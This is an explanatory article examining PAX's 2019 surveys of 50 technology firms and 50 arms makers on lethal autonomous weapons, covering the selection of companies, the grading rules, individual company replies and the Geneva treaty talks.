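# PAX's 2019 surveys of tech firms and arms makers on lethal autonomous weapons

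## Why did a peace organisation question companies about autonomous weapons?

In 2019 the Dutch peace organisation PAX published two surveys of companies whose work could contribute to lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Frank Slijper, Alice Beck, Daan Kayser and Maaike Beenes wrote the first, *Don't be evil?*, published on 19 August. It covers 50 technology firms, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, in 12 countries. *Slippery Slope* (Slijper, 2019), published in November, covers 50 arms companies, from Lockheed Martin and Boeing to small makers of niche products. For both surveys, PAX sent the companies a short questionnaire, added information from public sources and graded each firm "best practice", "medium concern" or "high concern".

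PAX is based in Utrecht and works in about 15 conflict areas, including Syria, Iraq and South Sudan. It also campaigns for disarmament, and it took part in the processes that led to the treaties on landmines (1997), cluster munitions (2008) and nuclear weapons (2017). It co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of civil society groups formed in October 2012 to seek a treaty against the development, production and use of autonomous weapons. The Campaign was growing quickly at the time of the surveys. It had more than 90 member organisations in more than 50 countries according to a PAX booklet of March 2019, and 129 in 60 countries by late October according to Slijper.

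PAX therefore opposed the weapons before it questioned the companies, and it was open about this. *State of AI* (Slijper, Beck and Kayser, 2019), the first publication of the project to which both surveys belong, gives the project's purpose as "dissuading the private sector from contributing to the development of lethal autonomous weapons".

### What PAX objected to

PAX defines a lethal autonomous weapon, popularly called a "killer robot", as a weapon system that can select and attack individual targets without meaningful human control. The definition depends on function rather than shape, so a tank, a fighter jet or a ship could qualify. Today's remotely piloted drones do not, because a person still picks the target and fires.

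This definition depends almost entirely on the words "meaningful human control". According to the Stop Killer Robots booklet, the operator must have enough information about the situation on the ground, and enough time, to make a considered legal and ethical judgement about the attack. Soldiers and manufacturers tend to use two less demanding standards, a human "in the loop", who must approve each attack, and a human "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. Someone who approves a strike after a two-second glance at a screen is in the loop, but would presumably fail PAX's test. PAX did not say exactly how much information or time is enough, and the booklet leaves the necessary level of control as an open question.

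In an interview for *We are on the verge of a no-win AI arms race*, an article on the American defence news site C4ISRNET, Slijper gave an example of how people can lose control over a weapon as time passes. If a missile lands five minutes after launch, there is little doubt about what it will hit. Slijper compared this with a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then destroys itself in hitting it. If it stays up for two days, civilians may arrive after the person who launched it has judged the area.

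Some existing weapons come close to being lethal autonomous weapons. The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, can circle for up to nine hours searching for enemy radar signals, then fly into the emitter without further instruction. PAX's booklet lists it among the "precursors" of killer robots, though it is not obvious from the wording of the definition why the Harpy doesn't count as one. PAX saw autonomy as a matter of degree, and Slijper and colleagues declined to draw conclusions about how autonomous any particular weapon was, since much of the technical information is secret. This partly explains why the later surveys asked companies about their policies, which outsiders can read.

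The objections to such weapons are moral, legal and strategic. The moral objection is that an algorithm should never make the decision to kill, because it does not understand the value of a human life. The legal objections concern the law of war, which requires an attacker to tell civilians from combatants and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. PAX doubts that software can do either. Its booklet gives the example of shepherds who carry guns to protect their flocks, whom software might mistake for combatants. It is also unclear whether the manufacturer, the programmer or the commander would be responsible for an unlawful killing.

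On security, Slijper argued that the weapons could lower the threshold for war, and that combat could escalate faster than people can respond. They would need no rare materials, so they might become cheap and spread to terrorists and warlords. He also cited the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who reasons that if the weapons don't each need a human supervisor, a small group can launch any number of them. Russell concludes that autonomous weapons are potentially weapons of mass destruction.

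Several governments disagreed, including Russia and the United States, which argued that autonomy could improve respect for the law of war by making force more precise. PAX answered that software has bugs and biases too, and that whoever deploys the weapon could program it to do something unacceptable. Hitting a target accurately is also different from correctly recognising that it is lawful. Better technology could still weaken the doubt about whether machines can tell civilians from soldiers, since that doubt is partly a prediction, but the moral objection does not depend on how well the machine performs.

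PAX accepted some military uses of AI. It had little objection to autonomous take-off and landing, navigation, refuelling or transport. A company could sell software to an army and still satisfy PAX, as long as it kept its products from being used to select or attack targets.

### The talks in Geneva

PAX wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons. Governments had been discussing these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN agreement that restricts or bans particular weapons. States had already used the CCW to outlaw blinding lasers before any army had deployed them, and PAX cited this as proof that a ban can precede deployment. By 2019, 29 states had called for a ban on autonomous weapons, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico. China was also among them, but it wanted to ban only the use of fully autonomous weapons, not their development or production.

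The talks produced little that was binding. In *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that states had come to agree that autonomy in weapons cannot be unlimited, but not on whether this called for new rules. The group was allotted seven days in 2019, three fewer than in earlier years, and its chair held informal sessions to make up the difference. In November the member states adopted a list of 11 guiding principles, ten of them carried over from 2018. The principles affirm that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, but they add no new prohibitions.

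States disagreed even about vocabulary. Most spoke of "human control", but the United States preferred "human judgement", and at its insistence the group's final report for 2019 dropped "human control" as a stand-alone phrase. At a session in August, the month of the first survey, the Russian delegation denied that autonomy was a key characteristic of the weapons. The CCW works by consensus, so a few governments could hold up an agreement. PAX was therefore asking companies to commit to a standard that diplomats could not get into their own report.

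### Why companies mattered

Slijper and colleagues wrote that states should lead the way to a ban, and PAX did not think companies could take their place. Slijper warned that without a ban, an arms race would probably lead less responsible firms to develop these weapons. In the meantime, somebody would still build the technology, and in AI that was often not the arms industry. Companies with mainly civilian customers had made most of the progress. The Pentagon knew this and had set up an office in 2015 to build closer ties with Silicon Valley.

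Much of what these companies make is dual-use technology, with both civilian and military applications. *Don't Be Evil* (2019), an article by Kayser and Beck in the Dutch foreign-policy magazine Clingendael Spectator, gives the example of Microsoft's HoloLens, a headset that lays digital images over the wearer's view. Microsoft designed it for technicians, doctors and gamers, but in November 2018 news came out that the company had won a $480 million contract to supply the US military with 100,000 headsets for training and combat. A firm without a policy could drift into weapons work this way, so PAX wanted each one to state its limits publicly.

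Another reason was the people who worked at these companies. "If you work for an arms company, you know what you're working for," Slijper told C4ISRNET. Engineers at a search engine or software company had not chosen to work on weapons, and many were disturbed to see their work used in military projects. They could also influence their employers, as Google employees did in 2018.

Project Maven prompted the surveys. The Pentagon had launched it in April 2017 to develop software that would help analysts with the huge volume of video from drones and other sensors. Kayser and Beck thought that such image analysis could become the basis for automatic targeting, though Maven itself was not a weapon. In April 2018 thousands of employees at Google, one of the contractors, signed an open letter calling on the company to withdraw, according to the Arms Control Association's *Few Tech Firms Limit Autonomous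 Weapons*. Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles that ruled out weapons work. Companies have since abandoned such commitments, according to Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war*, a 2026 study that PAX co-wrote.

The affair encouraged PAX because it showed that staff could change the course of one of the largest companies in the world. It was weaker evidence that staff pressure would keep the technology from the military. Slijper and colleagues noted that Amazon, Microsoft and a smaller firm called Clarifai went on working with the Pentagon on Maven. When one company refused, the project lost a supplier but others were willing to carry on, which is perhaps the best argument for approaching 50 firms at once.

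Some firms had needed no pressure from their staff. In 2014 Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian manufacturer, became the first company to pledge not to develop killer robots. More than 3,000 AI researchers and other scientists warned against the weapons in an open letter in 2015, and 116 technology companies asked the UN to ban them in another letter in 2017. The July 2018 pledge, drawn up by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, went further than either letter because signatories promised never to develop, produce or use lethal autonomous weapons themselves. By September 2019 more than 240 companies and organisations and over 3,200 individuals had signed it.

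Outsiders can learn little from a company's signature about what happens inside it when a defence ministry approaches, so PAX recommended internal measures as well as a public promise. It wanted an ethics committee to assess each new project, contracts to prohibit use of the technology in lethal autonomous weapons, and employees to know what they were working on and be free to discuss it. PAX also hoped for an effect beyond individual firms. Slijper argued that the more companies spoke out, the stronger the general norm of human control would become.

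The surveys of technology firms and arms producers were the second and third of four reports in the "Reprogramming War" series. The first, *State of AI*, came out in May 2019 and described military AI in seven countries: the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and South Korea. The last, *Conflicted intelligence* (Beck, Beenes and Kayser, 2020), came out in February 2020 and covered universities and research institutes. It opens with a case that resembles Google's. In February 2018 the South Korean university KAIST announced that it would develop AI for weapons with the arms maker Hanwha Systems. Scientists called for a boycott, and KAIST gave public assurances that it had no plans for lethal autonomous weapons. Here the pressure came from outside the institution, and KAIST risked its standing among other researchers.

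### The cluster-munitions lists

PAX had used public lists before. In October 2009 PAX, then called IKV Pax Christi, and the Belgian group Netwerk Vlaanderen published a list of 138 banks and other investors that financed makers of cluster munitions, which a 2008 convention prohibits (Cluster Munition Coalition, 2009). These weapons scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs over an area the size of a football stadium, and many of the bombs fail to explode and remain on the ground like landmines.

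New editions appeared almost every year. The ninth, *Worldwide Investments in cluster munitions* (Beenes and Uiterwaal, 2018), put seven producers on a "Red Flag List" and 88 financial institutions in a "Hall of Shame". It also listed 48 institutions that had ruled out all such investments in a "Hall of Fame", and 62 "Runners-Up" whose policies had gaps. These categories clearly resemble the three grades of 2019, and some of the same staff worked on both. Beenes was a principal author of the 2018 edition, and Slijper was one of its researchers. Three of the seven red-flagged producers, Hanwha, LIG Nex1 and Norinco, were later among the 50 arms makers in *Slippery Slope*.

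PAX had reason to think that the method worked. Two American manufacturers on the 2017 list, Textron and Orbital ATK, had since declared that they no longer produced cluster munitions. Beenes and Uiterwaal attributed this at least partly to pressure from the financial sector, though they were campaigners judging their own success. The investments on the list fell from 31 billion dollars to 8.7 billion within a year, but largely because those two companies were no longer on it. Still, both companies had stopped even though the United States had never joined the convention. This fits what Slijper told C4ISRNET about arms control in general, that a stigma can develop around a weapon even when some states refuse to cooperate.

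The cluster-munitions lists, however, came after a treaty and covered a product that a company either makes or does not. In 2019 there was no treaty on autonomous weapons and no agreed definition of them, and the decisive component might be image-recognition software that its maker also sold to hospitals. PAX could not simply name the producers, so it had to ask companies what they would refuse to make.

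## How did PAX choose, question and grade the firms?

PAX chose both sets of 50 companies by hand, not at random, so the share of firms with a bad grade is not an estimate for the whole industry.

### Choosing the companies

For the technology survey, PAX looked for firms with relevant products and actual or potential links to the military. The survey's press release, *Major Tech Companies may be putting world at risk from Killer Robots*, divides them into six groups: big tech, hardware, AI software and system integration, pattern recognition, autonomous and swarming aircraft, and ground robots. Gronlund's (2019) summary for the Future of Life Institute, *New Report*, lists all 50 firms with their home countries, projects and grades. Twenty are American, nine Chinese and six Israeli, and the other 15 come from nine more countries. The firms range from Apple and Samsung to AerialX, a Canadian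 firm whose DroneBullet finds and attacks other drones by itself.

Slijper chose the arms makers in three steps. He began with the 12 companies that ranked among the 20 largest on both the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) list and the list by the trade publication Defense News. None of the 12 was Chinese, although Slijper counts Chinese companies among the largest arms producers in the world. He then added companies from lower down the two top-100 lists that had become active in unmanned systems and increasingly autonomous weapons. Finally, he added about a dozen smaller specialists from outside the top 100.

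After the first 12, Slijper picked arms makers largely because they worked on autonomy, which is also one of the conditions for a grade of "high concern". A maker of loitering munitions was therefore already close to that grade when it entered the survey, and only a good answer could prevent it. This selection is reasonable if the aim is to find the companies that most need a policy, but it partly explains the large number of high-concern arms makers. Slijper wrote that he intended to illustrate the sector's role with a relevant range of companies, not to give an exhaustive overview.

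### The questions

The questionnaire for arms makers was very short. After giving its definition of lethal autonomous weapons, PAX asked whether the company was currently researching, developing or producing them, or key components of them. The company could answer yes, no or "prefer not to answer". PAX also asked whether the company had a position or policy to ensure that its work did not contribute to such weapons. It asked to see any such policy, and asked companies without one why they had none. PAX says it also asked the technology firms about their current activities and policies.

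A company would be very unlikely to answer yes to the question about current work. The questionnaire did not explain "meaningful human control", so each firm could apply its own understanding. A manufacturer of loitering munitions might sincerely reply that the soldier who launches one controls it. A truthful "no" also covers only the present. The question about policy is more revealing, because the company has to produce something that outsiders can read and later cite against it. Northrop Grumman, for instance, denied developing the weapons but acknowledged that it had no policy specifically on the subject.

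PAX said in its press release that it had made "numerous requests" to technology firms that never made their position clear. The emails from arms makers that Slijper cites arrived between 13 September and 14 October 2019. PAX replied to at least one of these companies, the Estonian robot maker Milrem, with further questions. For everything else it relied on public information, mainly from company websites and media outlets it trusted, many of which specialised in military affairs.

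### The grading rules

PAX applied three criteria to each company: whether it developed technology that could be relevant to lethal autonomous weapons, whether it worked on relevant military projects (or, for arms makers, on increasingly autonomous weapons), and whether it had committed to not contributing to lethal autonomous weapons. To grade a firm, PAX combined what it knew about the firm's work with what the firm had told it, rather than adding up points. It assigned the grades roughly as follows.

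| Known work | Answer to PAX | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant technology and military work | None, or nothing meaningful | High concern |
| Relevant technology and military work | Denies working on lethal autonomous weapons, but makes no clear commitment | Medium concern |
| No known relevant military work | None | Medium concern |
| Either | Clear commitment or policy | Best practice |

The requirements for the top grade differed slightly between the two surveys. A technology firm had to commit clearly to ensuring that nobody would use its technology to develop or produce lethal autonomous weapons. An arms maker needed "a clearly framed position or policy for keeping the human in the loop", in Slijper's words. That is a lower standard than meaningful human control. Leonardo, an Italian company with the top grade, even cited "human on the loop" as one of the standards it followed.

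The grading criteria for arms makers also overlap. A company that works on relevant technology and explains how it ensures human control is graded medium concern, but any company that explains how it ensures human control is graded best practice. The British firm QinetiQ fits both descriptions, because it builds a ground robot that can carry weapons and told PAX about its policy. Slijper's conclusions suggest that PAX decided such cases by judging how clear a firm's answer was. The best-practice firms had set out their safeguards clearly, while others, such as BAE Systems and Thales, had "a less clear position" but denied current work on the weapons. PAX did not publish a test for how clear an answer had to be.

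### Four cases

Microsoft had a contract to supply the US Army with headsets, and it was competing with Amazon for JEDI, a large Pentagon contract for cloud computing. Slijper and colleagues report that a research director at Microsoft replied to the survey, but not with the company's official position. PAX graded Microsoft "high concern". In Gronlund's paraphrase, that grade is for companies with relevant military work that "did not respond", which arguably does not describe Microsoft, since the director replied. According to the press release, the grade is for companies with such work that have not yet made a commitment. By that rule the grade is right, because the director's personal view did not commit Microsoft to anything.

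IBM had a longer military record in some respects. It had built supercomputers for nuclear weapons research, was doing research for the US Marine Corps, and had bid for JEDI without qualifying. It told PAX that it was not currently developing lethal autonomous weapons, but gave no assurance about how others might later use its technology. PAX graded it "medium concern". Both companies worked for the military and neither had made a commitment, so the difference in their grades came from one official sentence about IBM's current work. The subheading of PAX's press release presented IBM's statement as fact: "Google and IBM aren't building lethal Autonomous Weapons; Amazon and Microsoft won't say".

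Siemens replied that it was not active in this business area. It said it made extra checks where its components, technology or financing might serve a military purpose, and planned to publish principles for responsible AI later in the year. But it had no explicit policy on autonomous weapons, and PAX graded it "medium concern". The case shows that PAX did not accept a general code of ethics as a commitment. Gronlund also lists some military research by Siemens, including work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Apple received the same grade, although Gronlund lists no military projects for it and quotes no answer from the company.

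The strangest of the four cases is CASC, the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation. PAX knew that it makes two loitering munitions, the CH-901 and the WS-43, which counted as relevant work. But emails to the only public address PAX could find bounced, and the company's website had no contact form. PAX still graded it "high concern". The rule permits this because CASC did not respond in a meaningful way, but the company may never have seen the questions. The same happened with Norinco, another of the 50. Slijper disclosed the failed emails in an endnote, but the main table's policy column gives CASC the same dash as companies that received the questions and ignored them.

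The grade is defensible because CASC had given the public no assurance, whatever the reason. Still, PAX could easily have noted which companies it failed to reach, so that readers would know which others had chosen not to answer.

### How many firms answered

Eleven of the 50 arms makers replied to PAX, and eight of those answered the questions. Of the other three, Elbit would not go beyond its published information and Israel Aerospace Industries declined to take part. PAX therefore graded 42 companies without a substantive answer from them, choosing between medium and high concern based on what it could find out about their products.

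Six of the eight answers came from European companies, out of 15 surveyed. Only one of the 16 American companies answered, and none of the ten Chinese, Russian and South Korean firms did. The remaining answer came from Singapore.

Neither PAX's press release nor Gronlund's summary gives a response rate for the technology survey. Together they report official answers from 11 companies, seven of which received the top grade. If no other companies answered, the share of firms that did not reply was about the same for technology firms as for arms makers. More companies may have answered, since a summary need not mention every reply.

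### What a grade measures

The surveys' method seems to have attracted little published criticism, but PAX's own account contains much of what a critic would need. The grades are a poor guide to what a company's weapons can do, because PAX drew no conclusions from how autonomous a product appeared to be. They mainly record whether a company with relevant work had promised to keep humans in control and was willing to say so.

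PAX's grades make sense as a measure of whether a company had publicly set a limit, rather than of how dangerous the company is. General Robotics, an Israeli company, makes Dogo, an armed combat robot that a soldier controls remotely. Its chief executive told PAX that a human must supervise the weapon and make the final decision, and PAX graded the company "best practice", one grade above Apple.

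Even as a measure of commitment, the grades are not entirely consistent, at least on the evidence Gronlund gives. Neurala, an American firm, sells software that identifies targets for military drones, and the US Air Force is a client. Gronlund reports no answer from Neurala, which should have meant a grade of high concern, but PAX graded it medium, perhaps because its chief executive had signed the 2017 open letter to the UN. Hivemapper, whose mapping software the Air Force could use to model bombing, received the top grade. Gronlund quotes its chief executive's answer that "we absolutely want to see a world where humans are in control" of lethal decisions, but this does not commit the company to any policy on what it will sell.

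PAX also seems to have counted police work as military work for some firms but not others. It rated the Chinese facial-recognition companies SenseTime and Yitu "high concern", though the only projects Gronlund lists for them are for the police. It rated Megvii, a SenseTime competitor that has described its aim as helping police analyse vehicles and people, "medium concern". PAX may have had other reasons for the difference, but the three criteria alone do not explain it.

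### Taking companies at their word

A company could improve its grade by emailing a good reply. PAX could not inspect laboratories or contracts, but it did read the answers critically. When BAE Systems wrote that human "input" was needed over the use of force, Slijper pointed out that input suggests a smaller role than control. He also compared the reply with a stronger statement BAE had made to the German organisation Facing Finance in 2018. When Milrem said that humans should always keep control, PAX asked how this applied to Milrem's own ground vehicle and to the arms companies it worked with. Milrem replied that the vehicle's autonomy was only for driving, and that the company chose partners with the same values.

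These checks can catch vague or inconsistent wording, but not false statements. PAX's recommendations partly address this problem, since an ethics committee or a contract clause is easier to verify than an attitude. The technology firm VisionLabs, for example, said that its contracts prohibited military use and that it monitored what its partners built. But PAX did not require such measures for the top grade, so a company with only a well-phrased principle could get the same grade as one with a working system of enforcement.

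The companies' public descriptions of their products have a similar weakness. For years, Slijper writes, arms makers treated "autonomous" as a selling point, and some used it for products that were merely automated. Once the weapons became controversial, many began to mention a "human in the loop" instead. Lockheed Martin called its LRASM anti-ship missile "autonomous" until 2014. The Pentagon describes it as semi-autonomous. Both have declined to explain how the missile selects targets, because the information is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the missile changed along with the wording. PAX warned readers to keep this in mind, but could not avoid the problem altogether, because one of its criteria was whether a company worked on "increasingly autonomous weapons", and it had to judge that partly from the companies' own advertising.

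Slijper also found plenty of public information about Western companies but little about Chinese ones and, to some extent, Russian and South Korean ones. This probably helps secretive companies, because PAX grades a firm that doesn't answer as "high concern" if it has known military work, but only "medium concern" if PAX knows nothing relevant about it. Seven of the nine Chinese technology companies received the medium grade, and Gronlund quotes no survey answer from any of them. Some of them may have had no military work, but the grade doesn't distinguish them from firms whose military work PAX failed to discover. PAX acknowledges this by saying only that these firms are "not known" to be working on relevant technology.

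### Is silence a reason for concern?

PAX's argument about silent companies does not assume that they have something to hide, since a firm can drift into weapons work without intending to. In the press release, Kayser called clear public policies an essential way to prevent this. In the Clingendael Spectator, he and Beck added that the public debate would be better informed if companies stated which AI technology they would and would not develop. On this view, a company's reason for staying silent hardly matters, because the public lacks an assurance either way.

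Slijper went further in the same press release, asking "Why are companies like Microsoft and Amazon not denying" that they are developing these weapons. The question implies that an innocent company would have issued a denial, which is a much weaker argument. A company may have a rule against answering surveys, lawyers who dislike promises about future products, or contracts it cannot discuss. It may also see no benefit in answering a campaign to ban something its customers are interested in. Since 39 of 50 arms makers did not reply at all, silence was the normal response and is weak evidence about any one of them.

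Companies also stay silent when outsiders ask about AI in areas other than weapons. The World Benchmarking Alliance, which assesses large companies, found that nine companies published AI principles for the first time in 2025, down from 19 in 2024. Oracle, which PAX had graded "high" in 2019, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which it had graded "medium", still had none. Some of the companies without principles had repeatedly failed to respond even to investors.

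The word "concern" fits PAX's evidence reasonably well, since one can be concerned about a company without accusing it of anything. The press release was worded less carefully. It named Microsoft and Amazon among the "highest risk" companies that might be endangering the world "through killer robot development", but PAX had established only that the two companies did relevant military work and had not made a commitment.

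## What did the firms answer, and which grades did they get?

The technology firms did better than the arms makers, although few companies in either survey received the top grade.

| Survey | Best practice | Medium concern | High concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology firms (August 2019) | 7 | 22 | 21 |
| Arms makers (November 2019) | 4 | 16 | 30 |

The two rows are not directly comparable, because PAX chose and judged the groups differently. It picked many of the arms makers because they were already working on autonomous systems, which made a bad grade more likely. But the top grade was easier for arms makers to earn, because they needed only a clear policy of keeping a human in the loop, while a technology firm had to rule out any use of its technology in lethal autonomous weapons. The gap between 21 and 30 is therefore a poor measure of how much more careless the arms industry was.

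The medium grade is the hardest to interpret. Of the arms makers, 42 gave no substantive answer and only 30 were graded high concern, so at least 12 of the 16 graded medium concern were among those 42. Gronlund reports official answers from four of the 22 technology firms with the medium grade: Airobotics, IBM, Percepto and Siemens. For most of the others, the grade probably means that PAX had found no relevant military work.

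### The technology firms with the top grade

The seven were Google, SoftBank, VisionLabs, Animal Dynamics, Arbe Robotics, General Robotics and Hivemapper. PAX's blog post *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and the tech sector*, which accompanied the survey, quotes the first four as examples for other companies to follow.

Google relied on the AI Principles it had published in 2018, after the protest over Project Maven. They exclude weapons and any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help others to do so. The word "principal" could allow software that helps soldiers find targets but has a different main purpose. Google told PAX that it had since set up a formal process to assess new projects, products and deals, and had carried out more than 100 reviews. In each one, it considered how severe, widespread and likely the best and worst outcomes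 were. Few other firms described a procedure, but the answer PAX published from Google does not include the number of projects it rejected.

SoftBank, a Japanese telecommunications and investment group, made the broadest statement. It said it had no weapons business and "no intention to develop technologies that could be used for military purposes". Taken literally, this would rule out much of robotics, yet SoftBank owned Boston Dynamics and Schaft, two robot makers with links to DARPA. SoftBank could hardly guarantee that their machines had no military use, so its answer is better read as a statement of intent.

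VisionLabs, the Russian firm that banned military use in its contracts, made the promise that would be easiest to enforce. Its software identifies a business's customers from photos or videos, and the company worked with more than ten banks, so the ban may have cost it little business. Arbe Robotics, an Israeli company that had moved from military and security work to cars, told PAX that it "will sign agreements with customers" confirming that they did not use its technology for military purposes. The future tense suggests that some of these agreements did not exist yet.

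Animal Dynamics, a spin-off from Oxford University's zoology department, was closer to the military. It had developed a small drone, Skeeter, with money from the British government's defence laboratory. In March 2019 it bought a software company whose product allows Skeeters to fly as a swarm. Its chief executive, Alex Caccia, told PAX that under the company's charter and its relationship with Oxford, "we will not weaponize or provide 'kinetic' functionality to the products we make". He thought it was futile to try to halt the development of autonomy, but urgent to legislate against harmful uses. His promise rules out putting explosives on Skeeter, but it does not obviously prevent an army from using a swarm to find targets for another weapon.

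General Robotics and Hivemapper objected only to taking lethal decisions away from people, not to military work. PAX gave the same grade, "best practice", to VisionLabs, which refused military uses, and to General Robotics, which supplies robots to counter-terrorist units. This is consistent with PAX's aim of keeping humans in control of weapons, but it means that some of the seven companies with that grade take part in the arms trade.

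Small differences in wording seem to have decided some grades. Percepto, an Israeli maker of patrol drones for industrial sites, replied that lethal weapons were "completely out of the scope of our work", and PAX graded it "medium concern". SoftBank similarly said it had no weapons business, but it also said something about the future. PAX presumably read Percepto's reply as describing its current market, which could change.

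### The technology firms of high concern

Amazon and Oracle did not answer PAX. Both had bid for JEDI, a $10 billion Pentagon cloud-computing contract that would connect the department's headquarters with soldiers on the ground. In the Clingendael Spectator, Kayser and Beck quote a Pentagon official responsible for the project as saying it was "truly about increasing the lethality of our department". Amazon was the likely winner when the survey appeared. Its chief executive had warned that the United States would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Defense Department.

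Oracle had failed to qualify for the Pentagon's JEDI contract and filed several complaints, partly about the decision to use a single supplier. If Oracle had sent PAX the same short denial as IBM, it would probably have received the same medium grade.

The JEDI contract was only indirectly connected with autonomous weapons. A cloud service can hold almost any kind of data, and PAX did not show that the contract included software for choosing targets. PAX was concerned that Amazon had set no public limit on what the military could do with its technology. The same applies to Intel, which DARPA had selected in 2017 to work on HIVE, a platform that uses machine learning to handle large amounts of data.

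In March 2019 Palantir, an American data-analysis company, won an army contract worth more than $800 million for a system that soldiers would use in combat zones. Anduril, a young American defence company, had developed Lattice, which gives soldiers a view of the front line. According to Gronlund, Lattice can also identify targets and direct unmanned vehicles into combat. Anduril had also worked on Project Maven, as had Clarifai, which makes image-recognition software.

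Anduril and Clarifai replied only to decline, in almost the same words, according to the full survey by Slijper and colleagues. PAX's press release listed both, together with Palantir and AerialX, among companies that "did not reply to numerous requests to clearly define their position". For Anduril and Clarifai, this is true only in the sense that their replies defined no position, but a reader would naturally assume that they had not replied.

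AerialX is the clearest example of why PAX worried about products with a harmless first use. Its DroneBullet is a small kamikaze drone that recognises an approved type of target, such as a rogue drone, and flies into it. Kayser and Beck thought it easy to imagine the same system with a different library of targets. They had some evidence, since AerialX was already modifying the DroneBullet to carry a warhead as a loitering munition. The DroneBullet is far fewer steps away from being a lethal autonomous weapon than JEDI is, but Amazon and AerialX received the same grade.

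At least one company in this group, SparkCognition, openly disagreed with PAX. The founder of the American AI firm, which had worked with the British Army, believed restrictions on autonomous weapons would stifle progress and innovation. Other firms may have shared this view without saying so, in which case a request for a policy was unlikely to persuade them to adopt one.

### What the arms makers answered

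None of the eight arms makers that answered said it was developing lethal autonomous weapons, so their grades depended on their answers to the second question, about policy. Slijper judged that the four best-practice companies, QinetiQ, Volvo's French subsidiary Arquus, Milrem and Leonardo, had clearly set out their safeguards. He found the positions of BAE Systems, Northrop Grumman, Thales and Singapore's ST Engineering less clear.

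QinetiQ gave the most complete answer. Its ethics committee had written a group-wide policy, which the main board had approved. The policy prohibits any system "capable of firing a weapon without human intervention". QinetiQ added that on its armed ground robots only trained military personnel could decide on "target acquisition and firing". If personnel controlled only the firing, software could pick the target and a soldier could merely confirm it.

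Arquus makes armoured vehicles, some of them self-driving. It was the only one of the four to adopt PAX's standard, replying that a weapon should be "at all times under meaningful human control" and should never open fire autonomously. The questionnaire contained the phrase "meaningful human control", so the words were easy to repeat, and Arquus did not explain what it meant by them.

Milrem's answer depends partly on other companies. The Estonian firm makes THeMIS, a tracked vehicle on which several large arms producers have mounted and tested weapons. Milrem argued that because its partners shared its values, the final product would reflect those values. But in September 2019 Raytheon and Lockheed Martin test-fired anti-tank missiles from a modified THeMIS, and neither had answered PAX's questions about its values. Milrem gave a firmer assurance about its own software, which steers the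 vehicle between waypoints and around obstacles but, the company said, could not target anything autonomously.

Leonardo's top grade is the most doubtful. The Italian company said that autonomous systems in safety-critical settings "must be subject to supervision and human control", and promised to respect the law of war. Yet Slijper's examples of its work include the dual-mode Brimstone missile, made by MBDA, a joint venture of Leonardo, Airbus and BAE Systems. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which Slijper cites, people assign Brimstone an area and a type of target, and the missile then finds a match, whereas most guided missiles fly to a target that a person has already chosen. Brimstone has no mode that keeps a human in the loop after launch.

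Leonardo could argue that whoever sets the area and the target type exercises human control. Under that interpretation, its policy permits a missile that selects the individual target by itself, which is very close to what PAX wanted to prevent. Slijper acknowledged that some of the best-practice companies might still make weapons with a degree of autonomy. He reports no follow-up question to Leonardo about Brimstone, though PAX did question Milrem about its vehicle. In 2019 MBDA also presented a plan to put six Brimstones on Milrem's THeMIS, which would combine the products of two companies with the top grade.

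### The four less clear answers

BAE Systems wrote that it supported its customers' view that the use of force needs "human input". "Input" is weaker than "control", as Slijper objected, but the reference to customers matters at least as much, because it makes the standard depend on what armies want, which could change. BAE's 2018 statement was stronger and gave the company's own view that there should always be a "human in the loop" for decisions such as the use of lethal force. Under PAX's rule for arms makers, that sentence would probably have earned the top grade.

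The wording seems more than a slip given Taranis, an experimental combat drone that a BAE-led team developed. As Slijper describes it, the aircraft would fly to a chosen area and identify a target automatically, and a human operator would verify the information and approve the attack. That is human input, but whether it is meaningful control depends on how much the operator can see and how long they have to decide. *The Times* reported in 2016 that BAE was working on the assumption that customers might one day require an autonomous strike capability.

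Thales, a French company, also said less in its reply than in public. In January 2019 its chief executive, Patrice Caine, told journalists, "It's not that difficult to say no to killer robots." When PAX asked for its policy, Thales described its programme for transparent and ethical AI, "where humans always remain in control", and said that it was preparing a charter. This wording is at least as strong as Leonardo's, but it concerns AI in general, and Thales did not apply it to weapons.

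Northrop Grumman denied working on weapons "without meaningful human control", repeating PAX's own phrase, and cited its general human rights policy rather than a policy specific to autonomous weapons. ST Engineering also denied such work and said it complied with Singapore's laws, UN sanctions and the treaties Singapore had signed. This committed the company to very little, since no treaty prohibited autonomous weapons.

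### Why PAX singled out loitering munitions

Slijper thought that loitering munitions in particular risked becoming lethal autonomous weapons. Each one already carries the cameras, software and explosive it needs to complete an attack. In many models a person still chooses the target on a screen, but removing that person may require only a software change. The weapons were also spreading quickly. Only a handful of countries, most prominently Israel, had produced them ten years earlier, but by 2019 Slijper could also list makers in Turkey, China, Russia, Poland, Taiwan and Australia. They were becoming cheap too, and the Australian firm DefendTex wanted to cut the price of its model to about $500.

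Slijper's most prominent example was the Kargu, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM. It weighs less than seven kilograms, flies for up to half an hour and can reach targets 15 kilometres away. According to STM's general manager, up to 30 can attack together as a swarm. STM had delivered about 150 to the Turkish armed forces, and the manager suggested they would go to the Syrian border. Slijper also quotes *New Scientist*'s conclusion that Turkey would be the first country to use drones that can "find, track and kill people without human intervention".

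STM's own statements do not fully support that conclusion. A company video advertised the Kargu's "ability to autonomously fire-and-forget through the entry of the target coordinates". A person who enters the coordinates has chosen at least the place to attack, and a weapon can fly to a fixed point without recognising anybody. STM was also working on AI for the Kargu, including facial recognition, which would be far more worrying if it selected the victim. But Slijper does not show that the drones already delivered could select victims this way.

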